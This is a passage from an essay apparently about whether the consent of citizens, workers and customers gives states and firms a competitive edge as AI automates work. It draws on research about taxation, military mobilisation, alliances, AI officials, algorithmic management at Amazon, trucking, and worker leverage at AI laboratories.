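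Seed producers were able to return to older breeding lines and hand labour within a couple of years because they still had the seed, and a teenager can learn to remove tassels in a morning. A freight firm that had spent twenty years without experienced dispatchers would find it much harder to replace them.

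## Is the consent of citizens a competitive asset for states and alliances?

A state can use its citizens' judgment without their consent, but it also needs them to pay taxes, obey laws and sometimes fight. They do these things more readily if they think the government has a right to ask. Consent may therefore help a state compete, and a government that overrides its citizens may lose some of that advantage. How much it would lose depends on what states have gained from consent in the past, and on which of those gains will last once AI systems can do much of the citizens' work.

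### Belief and moral standing

*Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler 2009) treats legitimacy as a matter of what people believe, as most political scientists do. Philosophers more often ask whether officials have the right to govern. If all of a king's subjects believe that God chose him, he is legitimate in the political scientists' sense, but a philosopher would still ask whether he has the right to rule.

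Competition between states responds only to whether citizens believe their government has the right to rule, not to whether the belief is true. People who hold this belief pay as much tax even if they are mistaken. So even good evidence that legitimacy makes states stronger would not show that competition favours governments that deserve to rule.

Levi and colleagues distinguish feeling obliged to obey from actually obeying. A frightened taxpayer may pay as much as a willing one, but the state has to spend more on inspectors. Good services don't guarantee willingness either. A foreign occupier might run excellent hospitals and still face a population that wants it gone. Levi (2019) argues that a government's trustworthiness is at best necessary for people to see it as legitimate, and never sufficient.

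Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024), in *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, argue that a great power needs a social contract suited to its time, though they call this a hypothesis, not a definitive finding. One of their supporting cases is early industrial Britain, whose aristocracy they credit with enduring legitimacy. But most Britons couldn't vote, so Britain's rise is better evidence for the value of acceptance than of consent that people could have refused.

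### Taxes

Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) calls most taxpaying "quasi-voluntary" because people choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. People choose to pay as long as they believe that the government will keep its promises and that others are paying too.

The standard economic model leaves willingness out. Suppose the chance of detection is p, and an evader who is caught owes the tax plus a fine equal to a fraction f of it. On average, evasion pays if:

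p × (1 + f) < 1

If the fine is 75% of the unpaid tax, on top of the tax itself, evasion is profitable on average unless the chance of detection is above 57%. The American tax authority audits well under 1% of individual returns, yet it estimates that people pay about 85% of what they owe, voluntarily and on time.

Most of the difference probably comes from how income is reported and taxed, rather than from consent. Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers report to the tax authority and tax before paying out, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. An audit experiment in Denmark, published by Henrik Kleven and colleagues in 2011, found a similar pattern. Misreported wages are much more likely to be detected than the audit rate suggests.

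Citizens' willingness to comply still seems to matter somewhat. *Tax Morale* (Luttmer and Singhal, 2014) reports that tax administrators strongly emphasize voluntary compliance, although economists' models have concentrated on enforcement. In *Voice and Punishment*, an online experiment in 50 countries, people's attitudes to paying tax improved when they could tell the government how they wanted it to spend the money, and when the researchers drew attention to efforts against corruption. *Legitimating beliefs* (Levi and Sacks) linked effective government and fair procedures in African countries to people's willingness to defer to the tax authorities.

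These findings are based on what people say they would pay, which may be more than they do pay. MIT GOV/LAB's *Taxation and Accountability in Developing Countries* (2019) reviews research on what raises tax payments and finds the strongest evidence for public services and the threat of punishment, with weaker evidence for political legitimacy. *From the Lab to the Field* (2016) concludes that taxpaying depends on both willingness and strong institutions, and that coercion is an expensive way to collect taxes, particularly in poor countries. So consent probably lowers the cost of collecting taxes, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

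### Credit

Wars usually cost more than current taxes can cover, so governments borrow. A king can refuse to repay, and no court can make him. Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast argue in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003) that representative government solves this problem, because lenders and their allies can use the legislature to punish a government that defaults. On their account, cheap credit helped Britain outlast France between 1688 and 1815, and later helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union.

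A lower interest rate lets a government carry more debt for the same annual payment. With £1 million a year to spend on interest, it can carry a debt of £33 million at 3%, but only £17 million at 6%. Britain paid as much as 14% in the early 1690s and about 3% by the 1730s.

Two studies cast doubt on this theory, however. Parliament gained control of the government's finances after the revolution of 1688, but Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades, and moved mainly with wars and political unrest. Sebastian Saiegh (2005) studied developing countries and found that democracies paid no less to borrow than autocracies did, and were more likely to reschedule their debts.

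In Britain, too, only a small group's consent mattered. Lenders had a voice in Parliament, while ordinary people paid the taxes on beer and salt that covered the interest. This suggests that a state gains from giving a veto to people who can withhold something it needs, but not necessarily from giving one to everybody.

### Armies

In the nineteenth century, railways made it possible to move and feed armies of millions. Governments then needed far more from ordinary men than when small professional forces did most of the fighting. John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2016) that this need repeatedly led governments to give poorer people political rights. In 1918, Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men and many women over 30, increasing the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million.

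Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage make a related argument about taxation in *Taxing the Rich* (2016). When the state conscripted young men, many people thought it fair to tax the rich more heavily too. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and top rates rose much more in countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War than in those that stayed out of it.

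But governments can raise mass armies without offering much in return. Russia mobilised about 15 million men in the First World War without a comparable extension of rights. That regime collapsed in 1917, but its Soviet successor mobilised even more people in the Second World War and won. Adam Przeworski (2009) argues that elites gave workers the vote mainly because they feared revolution. His explanation and the military one are hard to separate, because military training also makes a returning conscript a more dangerous revolutionary.

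Whether these rights produce better armies matters more to a state's competitors than how armies won people the rights. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam report in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies won about three-quarters of the wars they fought after 1815, including 93% of the wars they started and 63% of those in which another state attacked them. They attribute this record to elected leaders, who choose wars more carefully because they can lose office if they lose a war, and to democratic soldiers, who show more initiative.

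These percentages rest on a few dozen cases, so they depend heavily on how researchers count them. When Alexander Downes (2009) added wars that ended in draws and put states that joined a war later in a separate category, the advantage of democracies was no longer statistically significant. He also points to Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965 despite doubting that he could win it, partly because he feared that backing down would hurt him politically.

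### Growth

Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson (2019) give the best-known estimate of democracy's economic effect. Using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, they found that becoming democratic raised income per person by about 20% over the following 25 years.

That gain is substantial for the people who receive it but would change the balance between states fairly little. If democracies and autocracies each produced half of the world's output, a 20% rise in the democracies' output would increase their share to 54.5%. The gain also happens only once, so democracies wouldn't keep pulling ahead as a firm with a permanently higher growth rate would.

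Other economists dispute even this gain. Countries often become democratic for economic reasons, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. José Ruiz Pozuelo, Amy Slipowitz and Guillermo Vuletin (2016) asked experts why each country had become democratic, and found no effect on growth in those that did so for non-economic reasons. But Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with the lights visible from satellites and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35%. If so, studies based on official figures may understate the benefit of democracy.

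The evidence on innovation is also mixed. *Tearing at the Seams* (Von Knebel, 2026) cites a study of 132 countries that found autocracies less innovative, and two other studies that found no such link.

### Which advantages depend on needing people

AI threatens some of these advantages much more than others. Consent helps with taxes and armies largely because the state needs the people who work and fight, while it helps with credit and alliances because lenders and allies need reasons to trust the state.

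| What consent has helped with | Why it helped | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | Willing workers are cheaper to tax | Less income comes from wages, and evasion is easier to detect |
| Mass armies | Soldiers fight better for a state that gives them rights | Autonomous weapons replace soldiers |
| Growth | Schools and freedoms produce skilled workers | AI systems supply much of the skill |
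| Credit | A legislature can punish default | Lenders still need a reason to expect repayment |
| Orderly succession | Losers expect another chance to win | Machines can protect a ruler but don't settle who comes next |
| Willing allies | Allies expect the state to keep its word | Allies also have to trust its AI systems |

Von Knebel reviews the explanations for democracy's success and expects automation to weaken nearly all of them. He notes that democracy has already been rare for most of the history of states. Some of the damage could be hard to reverse. He cites research finding that about four-fifths of democracies break down once they start becoming more autocratic, and that economic development makes such a decline less likely to start but doesn't stop one that has already started.

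Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the loss of leverage could affect public institutions. Elites accepted public schools and wider voting rights partly because they needed literate workers who didn't riot, and AI could remove that need.

He adds that governments would come to rely on taxes from AI companies, which could demand a say in how governments spent the money. Some wealth might not be taxed at all. In one of his examples, a family converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or hires cooks, so there are no sales, profits or wages to tax.

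Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme. A government could still tax the family's land, or the electricity its robots use. The rich also need protection from one another. An owner with a hundred robots has good reason to want courts that can restrain an owner with a million, and those courts might keep protecting other people too. But oligarchs could instead set up a court that heard only their own disputes.

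The advantages based on trust are more durable, although consent isn't the only way to get them. European monarchies often had orderly successions because the crown passed to the eldest son, whatever his subjects thought of him. In 2025, China's government paid less than 2% to borrow for ten years, while America's paid more than 4%. Low inflation and restrictions on moving money abroad explain much of that gap, but China's low rate still shows that an autocracy can borrow cheaply. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, suggest that advanced AI could also help people and groups make credible commitments about their future actions. A government that could commit to repaying its debts this way would have less need of a legislature to reassure its lenders.

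### A state that is too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues allow that AI could weaken governments as well as strengthen them. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Outside the corridor, the state either dominates everyone or is too weak to enforce its laws and provide basic services.

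AI could make a state more or less dependent on its citizens' cooperation. Governments can only regulate what they can observe, and AI would let them observe far more. But people could use AI to build complicated financial structures, invent false identities or carry out so many transactions that nobody could follow them. If ordinary citizens could do this, a state might need their cooperation more than it does today. Much would depend on whether the citizens' systems were as good as the government's.

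Better observation can also remove leniency that people rely on without noticing. American drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and police officers usually ignore it. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and the company had to recall the software in 2022 because regulators could see that it was breaking the law. If AI watched every junction, drivers would face stricter enforcement than any legislature had deliberately chosen. Bullock and colleagues think this could prompt governments to fix bad laws, but it could also make existing ones oppressive.

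Officials can block the use of state power against citizens by ignoring a harmless offence or refusing an unjust order. Bullock and colleagues note that human officials bring loyalties and motives to their jobs, and that it is unclear whether AI systems could reliably do the same.

### The information that rulers lack

Von Knebel thinks democracy's advantage in processing information is the one AI is most likely to eliminate. Soviet planners couldn't handle enough information to run an economy well, but an AI system might. An autocracy that ignores privacy could even gather more data than a democracy.

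But frightened citizens, like Birch's drivers, may hide what they know. The economist Timur Kuran argues that the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone because people had hidden their opinions from one another as well as from the government. The revolution came as a surprise in East Germany even though the secret police there had about 90,000 full-time staff and many more informers. When a polling institute later asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, only 5% said yes.

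If citizens hide their discontent in public, an AI system that learns from their public statements will wrongly conclude that they are content. It might do better by studying what people buy, whom they meet and how they sound on the telephone, but people who know what the system looks for can learn to hide those signs too.

### Experiments with AI decisions

Citizens may accept a role for AI in government decisions if elected politicians still make them. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) gave 572 people descriptions of different ways to set the European Union's budget. When AI decided alone, people tended to see this as illegitimate. When AI made proposals and elected politicians decided, people rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians worked without AI. They still thought citizens had the most say under the existing arrangement, in which politicians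 decide without AI.

Whether people accept automated decisions also depends on what they think of the alternative. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) found that Black Americans could prefer automated traffic enforcement when Black officers were under-represented in the police. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found in Dutch experiments that people trusted automated decisions more when the government explained the reasons, and that access to the system's code helped less.

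These experiments asked about hypothetical decisions, and a person who accepts an algorithm in a survey might feel differently when it cancels her own benefits. They also measured whether people accept human involvement, not whether the human does anything useful. Ben Green (2022) reviewed policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people often can't perform the oversight expected of them. Their involvement can then make a faulty system look acceptable without correcting it.

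Australia's experience shows what can happen without that involvement. From 2015, the government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income from tax records, a method far cruder than modern AI. It demanded repayment from people whose earnings had simply varied over the year. Officials had previously checked many such cases by hand. A court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had expected the scheme to save money, but it had to give up or refund most of what it had claimed.

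### AI ministers and advisers

Some governments have begun to give AI systems official titles. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would make public contracts free of corruption. Opposition members disrupted parliament in protest and called the appointment unconstitutional. Rama was formally responsible for Diella's work, so voters could still hold a person accountable for it.

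The protests came from a party that already opposed Rama, so they show little about what Albanians in general thought. People who see their officials as corrupt might reasonably welcome a machine, but somebody still has to build and supervise it. By December 2025, prosecutors were investigating suspected bid-rigging by the head of the state agency that had developed Diella.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, drew criticism in August 2025 for saying that he used chatbots to get a second opinion. One researcher objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. The same year, the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would join its cabinet as an adviser from January 2026. Emiratis don't elect their cabinet, so they could not approve or reject the idea by voting.

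Europeans may be less hostile than these criticisms suggest. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of European respondents supported replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm, though a large majority in Britain opposed it. The question was hypothetical, and some respondents may have been expressing a low opinion of their politicians. None of this shows whether citizens would pay taxes or obey laws less willingly under AI officials, which is what matters for competition.

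### Allies by consent and by force

Athens held its alliance together first by consent and then by force. In 478 BC, Greek cities freely joined it in a league against Persia. When Naxos tried to leave a few years later, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Force worked for decades, and Athens kept collecting tribute from its allies. But after Athens lost a large fleet in Sicily in 413 BC, many of the allies revolted just when Athens most needed them.

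The Soviet Union had a similar problem with the Warsaw Pact. Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956 after its government announced that it was leaving the pact. The alliance's largest joint operation was the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, one of its own members. NATO had its own disputes, but the United States didn't need to garrison France to keep it from joining the Soviet side.

Consent also has drawbacks. NATO needs every member's approval to admit a new one, and Turkey and Hungary kept Sweden waiting for nearly two years before it joined in March 2024. Researchers also disagree about whether democracies keep their promises better than other states. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that democracies were less likely to abandon an ally in wartime, while Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) argued that changing governments and public opinion can make them less reliable.

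AI could reduce the number of troops a state needs to hold an ally by force. Suppose a willing ally contributes ten brigades. An unwilling one contributes eight, but the dominant state has to keep five of its own brigades there to prevent a revolt, so it gains only three. If surveillance and autonomous weapons reduce that garrison to one brigade, the dominant state gains seven. The willing ally still adds more, but the difference has fallen from seven brigades to three.

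Dependence on an ally's AI could achieve the same thing without a garrison. Carvalho warns that if American companies supplied most of the advanced AI in other democracies, the companies could cause the equivalent of a national strike by withdrawing it. He recommends that these countries develop their own systems. The United States showed this kind of leverage on a small scale in March 2025, when it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week.

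### Trust in an ally's AI systems

An ally that relies on another country's AI needs to know that the supplier can't secretly change it or switch it off. It would probably want to run the system on its own soil, have its own engineers test it, receive notice of every update, and see records of why the system acted as it did. NATO's members agreed in 2021 that military AI should be traceable and that people should be able to switch it off, but those principles don't give one member the right to inspect another's software. A full inspection could also reveal weaknesses that a spy might pass to an enemy.

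Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that needed two keys to launch, one held by a British officer and one by an American, so either country could veto a launch. Allies could share control of an AI system that plans a campaign over several weeks in a similar way. Joint approval would be too slow for a system that has to shoot down missiles within seconds, so allies would have to agree on that system's rules in advance and keep the power to withdraw their own weapons from it.

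In an alliance held together by force, the dominant state could avoid much of this negotiation by imposing one system on every member. That might make the alliance's forces easier to coordinate, but the other members would have reason to feed the system false information, and the dominant state would have to guard against its own allies.

### Manufactured acceptance

If states benefit from acceptance, they may learn to produce it without offering people any real choice. AI could help them persuade, watch or entertain citizens. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduce later unrest. He also expects AI to create virtual worlds absorbing enough to distract people from politics. According to von Knebel, autocracies that provide good services, as the Gulf states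 do, might be the most stable of all, since they would also have popular support.

People's acceptance of a government has little moral weight if the government's own power produced it. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that such acceptance doesn't help to justify that power. A driver who praises the government because a camera is watching her hasn't consented to its power, and neither has a driver who praises it sincerely but has never been able to hear it criticized.

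However, a state can fail Williams's test and still compete well. If manufactured belief makes people pay their taxes and accept their rulers, the state gains the same advantage as it would from freely given consent, possibly at less cost. The evidence that legitimacy helps states is therefore only a weak reason to expect competition to protect citizens' power to refuse.

Manufactured acceptance is less useful with people outside the state's control. Foreign lenders can read other newspapers and check whether the government has repaid its debts, and allies can compare its promises with what it did last time. A government that wants cheap foreign credit or willing allies still has to give them reasons to trust it, although they may care little about how it treats its own people.

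Suppressing dissent also makes it harder for a government to judge how much its citizens will tolerate. In late November 2022, protests against strict Covid rules broke out in several Chinese cities despite extensive surveillance, and the government dropped most of the rules within weeks. We can't tell how much the protests contributed, because the policy was also expensive and no longer containing the virus. But if citizens could have objected safely, they might have told the government sooner that they would no longer tolerate the rules. A secret ballot with a real alternative on it would provide that information, though it would also let citizens vote the government out.

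## Is the consent of workers and customers a competitive asset for firms?

A firm can't conscript workers or tax customers, so it depends on their consent more directly than a state does. Drivers can quit, and shoppers can buy elsewhere. If people dislike being overridden, overriding them should hurt a firm like Birch, perhaps through higher wages, careless work, lost sales or trouble with investors and regulators.

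Wages are the easiest of these costs to measure. In an experiment published in 2017, Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for American call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and conditions. The average applicant would give up 20% of wages to avoid a schedule the employer could set at short notice.

Resentful workers can cost a firm more than willing ones, but the cost may not appear until years later. Krueger and Mas (2004) studied a Firestone tyre factory in Decatur, Illinois, where in 1994 the company demanded longer shifts and lower pay for new hires, then replaced the workers who went on strike. Tyres made during the dispute failed unusually often, and Krueger and Mas estimate that the extra defects caused more than 40 deaths. Firestone recalled millions of tyres in 2000, and its parent company lost more than half its market value in four months.

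These costs could cancel Birch's gain, as an invented example shows. Suppose override lets each driver make extra deliveries worth $6,000 a year. If it also raises the share of drivers who quit each year from 30% to 90%, and replacing one costs $8,000, the extra turnover costs $4,800 per driver, which leaves Birch $1,200 ahead. But if drivers also want 5% more than their old wage of $50,000 to put up with the software, that adds $2,500 per driver and leaves Birch $1,300 behind.

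### Management by software

Management by software is already common in most large economies. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries found that 90% of American firms, an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% of Japanese firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. These figures include simple tools such as shift calendars, so they are a poor measure of override. Across the six countries, only 14% of firms used software to punish poor performance.

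Control is tighter for people who find their work through online platforms. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) cites a European survey of almost 4,000 such workers, in which 78% had their time tracked and 53% had their screens or keystrokes monitored. Those doing the most skilled tasks were managed the most intensively.

Amazon's American warehouses are the best-documented case. According to *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon tracks how many items each worker handles and how long each is idle. In some jobs, software ranks workers and automatically sends a written warning to the slowest 5%. Repeated warnings can lead to dismissal. In 2020, at least, the warnings went only to people working at less than half the expected rate. Amazon denies using fixed quotas and says it expects only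 what most of a site's staff already achieve.

The software can also dismiss people by mistake. Black Enterprise's *Amazon Warehouse Worker Fired While Recovering From On-The-Job Injuries, Lawsuit Says* describes the claim of Lashone Brown, who was on approved medical leave after surgery. He alleges that an automated attendance system counted his absences as unexcused and dismissed him, and that the personnel department admitted the error but didn't correct it. If so, staff at the firm knew about the mistake and didn't use their power to fix it.

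### Speed and injuries

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon ran something close to a trial of overriding its workers less. It stopped disciplining warehouse workers for slowness and gave them unlimited unpaid time off. Injury rates fell 40% below the previous year's. An internal team, Project Soteria, analysed data on about 423,000 employees, concluded that both changes had helped, and asked to keep them. According to the Senate HELP Committee, senior leaders refused because they worried about productivity and late deliveries.

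Soteria also found that in some warehouses a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. The warnings may not have caused the injuries, because a worker whose back already hurts may slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury. Much else about warehouse work also changed in the spring of 2020. Amazon calls the analysis unsound and points out that a judge in Washington state, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous.

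Amazon's strongest argument is that it has sped up deliveries while injuries have fallen. Its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. Amazon says the faster deliveries came from keeping products closer to customers, not from pushing workers harder. But *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found that Amazon's rate of serious injuries in 2024 was nearly twice that of other warehouses.

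Machines can reduce severe injuries while making a job more punishing. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones, mostly using records from 2016 to 2019. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), they found 40% fewer severe injuries in the robotic warehouses but 77% more of the less severe ones, such as strains. Robots took over some dangerous lifting, and the remaining workers repeated the same movements faster.

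The Soteria team later calculated that workers could pick 341 items an hour instead of 282 with no rise in injuries, but only if Amazon made several other changes, including a more than sixfold increase in unpaid time off and full staffing. The Senate staff found no sign that Amazon tried this. Regulators also gave it little reason to. Over two years, the federal safety agency proposed fines of less than $300,000 for more than 50 violations, while Amazon makes tens of billions of dollars a year.

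### Turnover and resistance

Amazon overrides its warehouse workers, but they are only partly subordinated because they can leave, and a great many do. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that turnover was about 150% a year before the pandemic. According to an internal memo leaked the following year, Amazon could run out of Americans to hire by 2024. The company has since raised pay and installed more robots, and it is still growing. High turnover made its methods more expensive but not uncompetitive.

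American trucking has had similar turnover for decades. In the late 2010s, large firms that haul full loads over long distances lost around 90% of their drivers a year. Firms that combine smaller loads from many customers offered better pay and more regular hours, and lost closer to 10%. Both kinds of firm have survived because they sell different services, so competition hasn't forced them to treat drivers alike.

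Trucking also provides some of the best evidence on what monitoring achieves. Thomas Hubbard (2003) estimated that on-board computers raised the use of the American trucks that carried them by about 13%. The gain came mainly from devices that let dispatchers locate trucks and send them new loads (integration, in the terms used here). Simpler recorders that only checked on drivers (surveillance) contributed much less. But with George Baker, Hubbard also found that as monitoring spread, fewer long-haul drivers owned their trucks. Owners look after their engines without being watched, so once firms could monitor drivers, they had less need for drivers to be owners, and more drivers became employees.

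Workers respond to monitoring in ways that can defeat it. American truckers have had to log their hours electronically since December 2017. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) found that drivers afterwards broke the limits on hours less often, but crashes didn't fall, and drivers at small firms committed more unsafe-driving offences such as speeding. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers, describes how they turn productivity tracking into a game and trick the system where they can.

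*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) pooled the research on electronic monitoring. Workers found monitoring stressful regardless of how employers did it, and monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance. Monitoring with a definite target can still benefit employers. When American restaurants installed software that flagged theft by waiters, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2015) found that revenue rose by about 7%, mostly because waiters sold more.

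Public pressure and competition have both led Chinese delivery platforms to treat riders better. A 2020 article in the magazine *Renwu* described how algorithms had cut the time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery from an hour to 38 minutes in two years, while riders ran red lights to keep up. Ele.me responded by adding a button that let customers agree to wait five or ten minutes longer, and its larger rival Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway. In February 2025 the retailer JD.com entered the business and offered its full-time riders social insurance, and Meituan quickly announced that it would do the same. Government pressure had also been building, so competition was only part of the reason firms offered riders better terms.

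### Firms that give workers power

A German reform provides the best evidence on whether giving workers formal power hurts a firm. Stock corporations in Germany had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. In August 1994 parliament abolished the rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared otherwise similar firms founded shortly before and shortly after the change.

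Jäger and colleagues found that firms with employee directors had more capital and outsourced less, although economists had long worried that owners would invest less if workers could use board seats to claim the returns. Wages were no higher relative to what similar workers earned elsewhere, and there was no clear effect on profits. In 1991, Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found slightly higher productivity and firm survival there, but no fewer workers quit.

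A third of a board can't block anything, so these results don't show that a veto is harmless. Employee directors can ask questions, argue and pass on what workers on the shop floor know. German firms with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats, though the shareholders' chair can break a tie. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) found that the stock market valued such firms 31% lower than firms where workers held a third. The larger firms also differ in other ways, so some of that gap may have nothing to do with workers' power.

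Research broadly favours high-involvement work, in which staff solve problems in teams and make more decisions themselves. Casey Ichniowski, Kathryn Shaw and Giovanna Prennushi (1997) studied 36 steel-finishing lines that did nearly the same job. Lines that combined teamwork, training, job security and incentive pay ran as scheduled about seven percentage points more of the time than traditional lines. Adopting a single practice made little difference. Using a national sample, Peter Cappelli and David Neumark (2001) found that such practices raised pay, but found only weak evidence that they raised productivity. Output per dollar of labour cost barely changed, so workers gained and firms did about as well as before.

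Workers at a car factory in Fremont, California, got something closer to a real veto. General Motors closed the plant in 1982 after years of defects and absenteeism of around 20%. It reopened two years later as a joint venture with Toyota, with most of the same workers and the same union. Any worker could now pull a cord to get help with a defect and, if necessary, stop the line. Quality soon approached that of Toyota's Japanese plants, and absenteeism fell below 5%. Toyota's system is among the most tightly integrated in manufacturing, so Fremont is a good example of integration without override. However, the cord gave workers much less say over the pace of work than over defects, and the union activists Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter called the system "management by stress".

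One possible reason such firms are so rare, even if they do as well as others, is that few people start them. Firms that their workers own and run are an example. Gabriel Burdín (2014) found that in Uruguay these firms were 29% less likely to close in a given period than comparable conventional ones. Few people start them, though, partly because workers have little capital and outside investors want control. Competition can therefore leave a trade full of firms like Birch even if firms like Alder fail less often.

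### Workers' responses to AI decisions

People don't always prefer a human boss or recruiter. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month after starting. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. But an interview is a single conversation, and an applicant gives up no power by having it with a machine.

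People react worse to surveillance. In experiments that Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published in 2024, people who thought an AI was watching them brainstorm felt less free, complained more and produced fewer ideas than people who thought a person was watching. The difference shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI was meant to help them improve rather than judge them.

Staff can also refuse quietly. In a 2025 survey by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, 31% of employees admitted undermining their employer's AI plans, for example by refusing to use the tools. Writer benefits from presenting roll-outs as difficult, and an employee who ignores a bad tool may be helping the firm. The OECD figures are more useful because they concern what firms did. Among firms without management software, cost was the main reason for not using it in all six countries. Staff resistance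 came second in every country except the United States, where a lack of skills did.

### What customers notice and what they pay for

Customers say they prefer dealing with people, but they don't always spend their money that way. In a survey of more than 5,700 customers by the research company Gartner, 64% said they would rather companies didn't use AI in customer service. Yet in San Francisco in spring 2025, a ride in one of Waymo's driverless cars cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, according to the fare-comparison app Obi. Waymo was gaining riders despite the higher price, and novelty explains only part of this.

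People value human involvement in some products. C. Blaine Horton and colleagues (2023) found that participants put a higher price on a picture when it was labeled as made by a person. In a 2025 experiment by Moritz Reis and colleagues, American adults rated doctors as less competent and less trustworthy when they were advertised as using AI. But customers who want a human artist or doctor may not want the nurse or the delivery driver to have a veto, and there is very little evidence on what customers would pay for that.

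A company's retreat from automation can show how much of it customers will accept. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive conceded that a focus on cost had lowered quality. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

Customers often can't tell how a firm runs. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) had chatbots or people phone more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to offer them loans. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as skilled staff. When chatbots said at the start of the call that they were machines, sales fell by about 80%. If a firm loses customers only when it discloses such practices, it has a reason not to disclose them.

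In April 2025, the chief executive of Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, published a memo saying the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Angry users posted that they were leaving. He later blamed his remarks for growth at the low end of the company's forecast, which was still 40% more daily users than a year before.

Jens Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) put Fair Trade labels on coffee in 26 American shops and found that sales rose by almost 10%. Buyers of the more expensive coffee stayed loyal when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper coffee fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%. If Alder could certify that its dispatchers may refuse a dangerous route, some customers would probably pay for that. But most of its customers are supermarkets buying the cheapest haulage, and they would behave more like the buyers of the cheaper coffee.

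### The AI laboratories

Workers' leverage should be strong at AI laboratories, which compete for a small number of researchers who could find another job within days. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back. Employees with this much leverage don't necessarily push for caution. OpenAI's employees used it to overrule a board whose duty was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, at a time when many of them expected to sell shares.

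*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed by one early count, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, but it doesn't ask for a pause. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who signed the letter, said in a comment reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* that companies and countries have an interest, by default, in pushing "the accelerator all the way down".

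Company leaders also signed the letter, so calling it a workers' revolt would be misleading. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. The letter was easy for the two companies to welcome because it asked a government to act and committed neither of them to anything.

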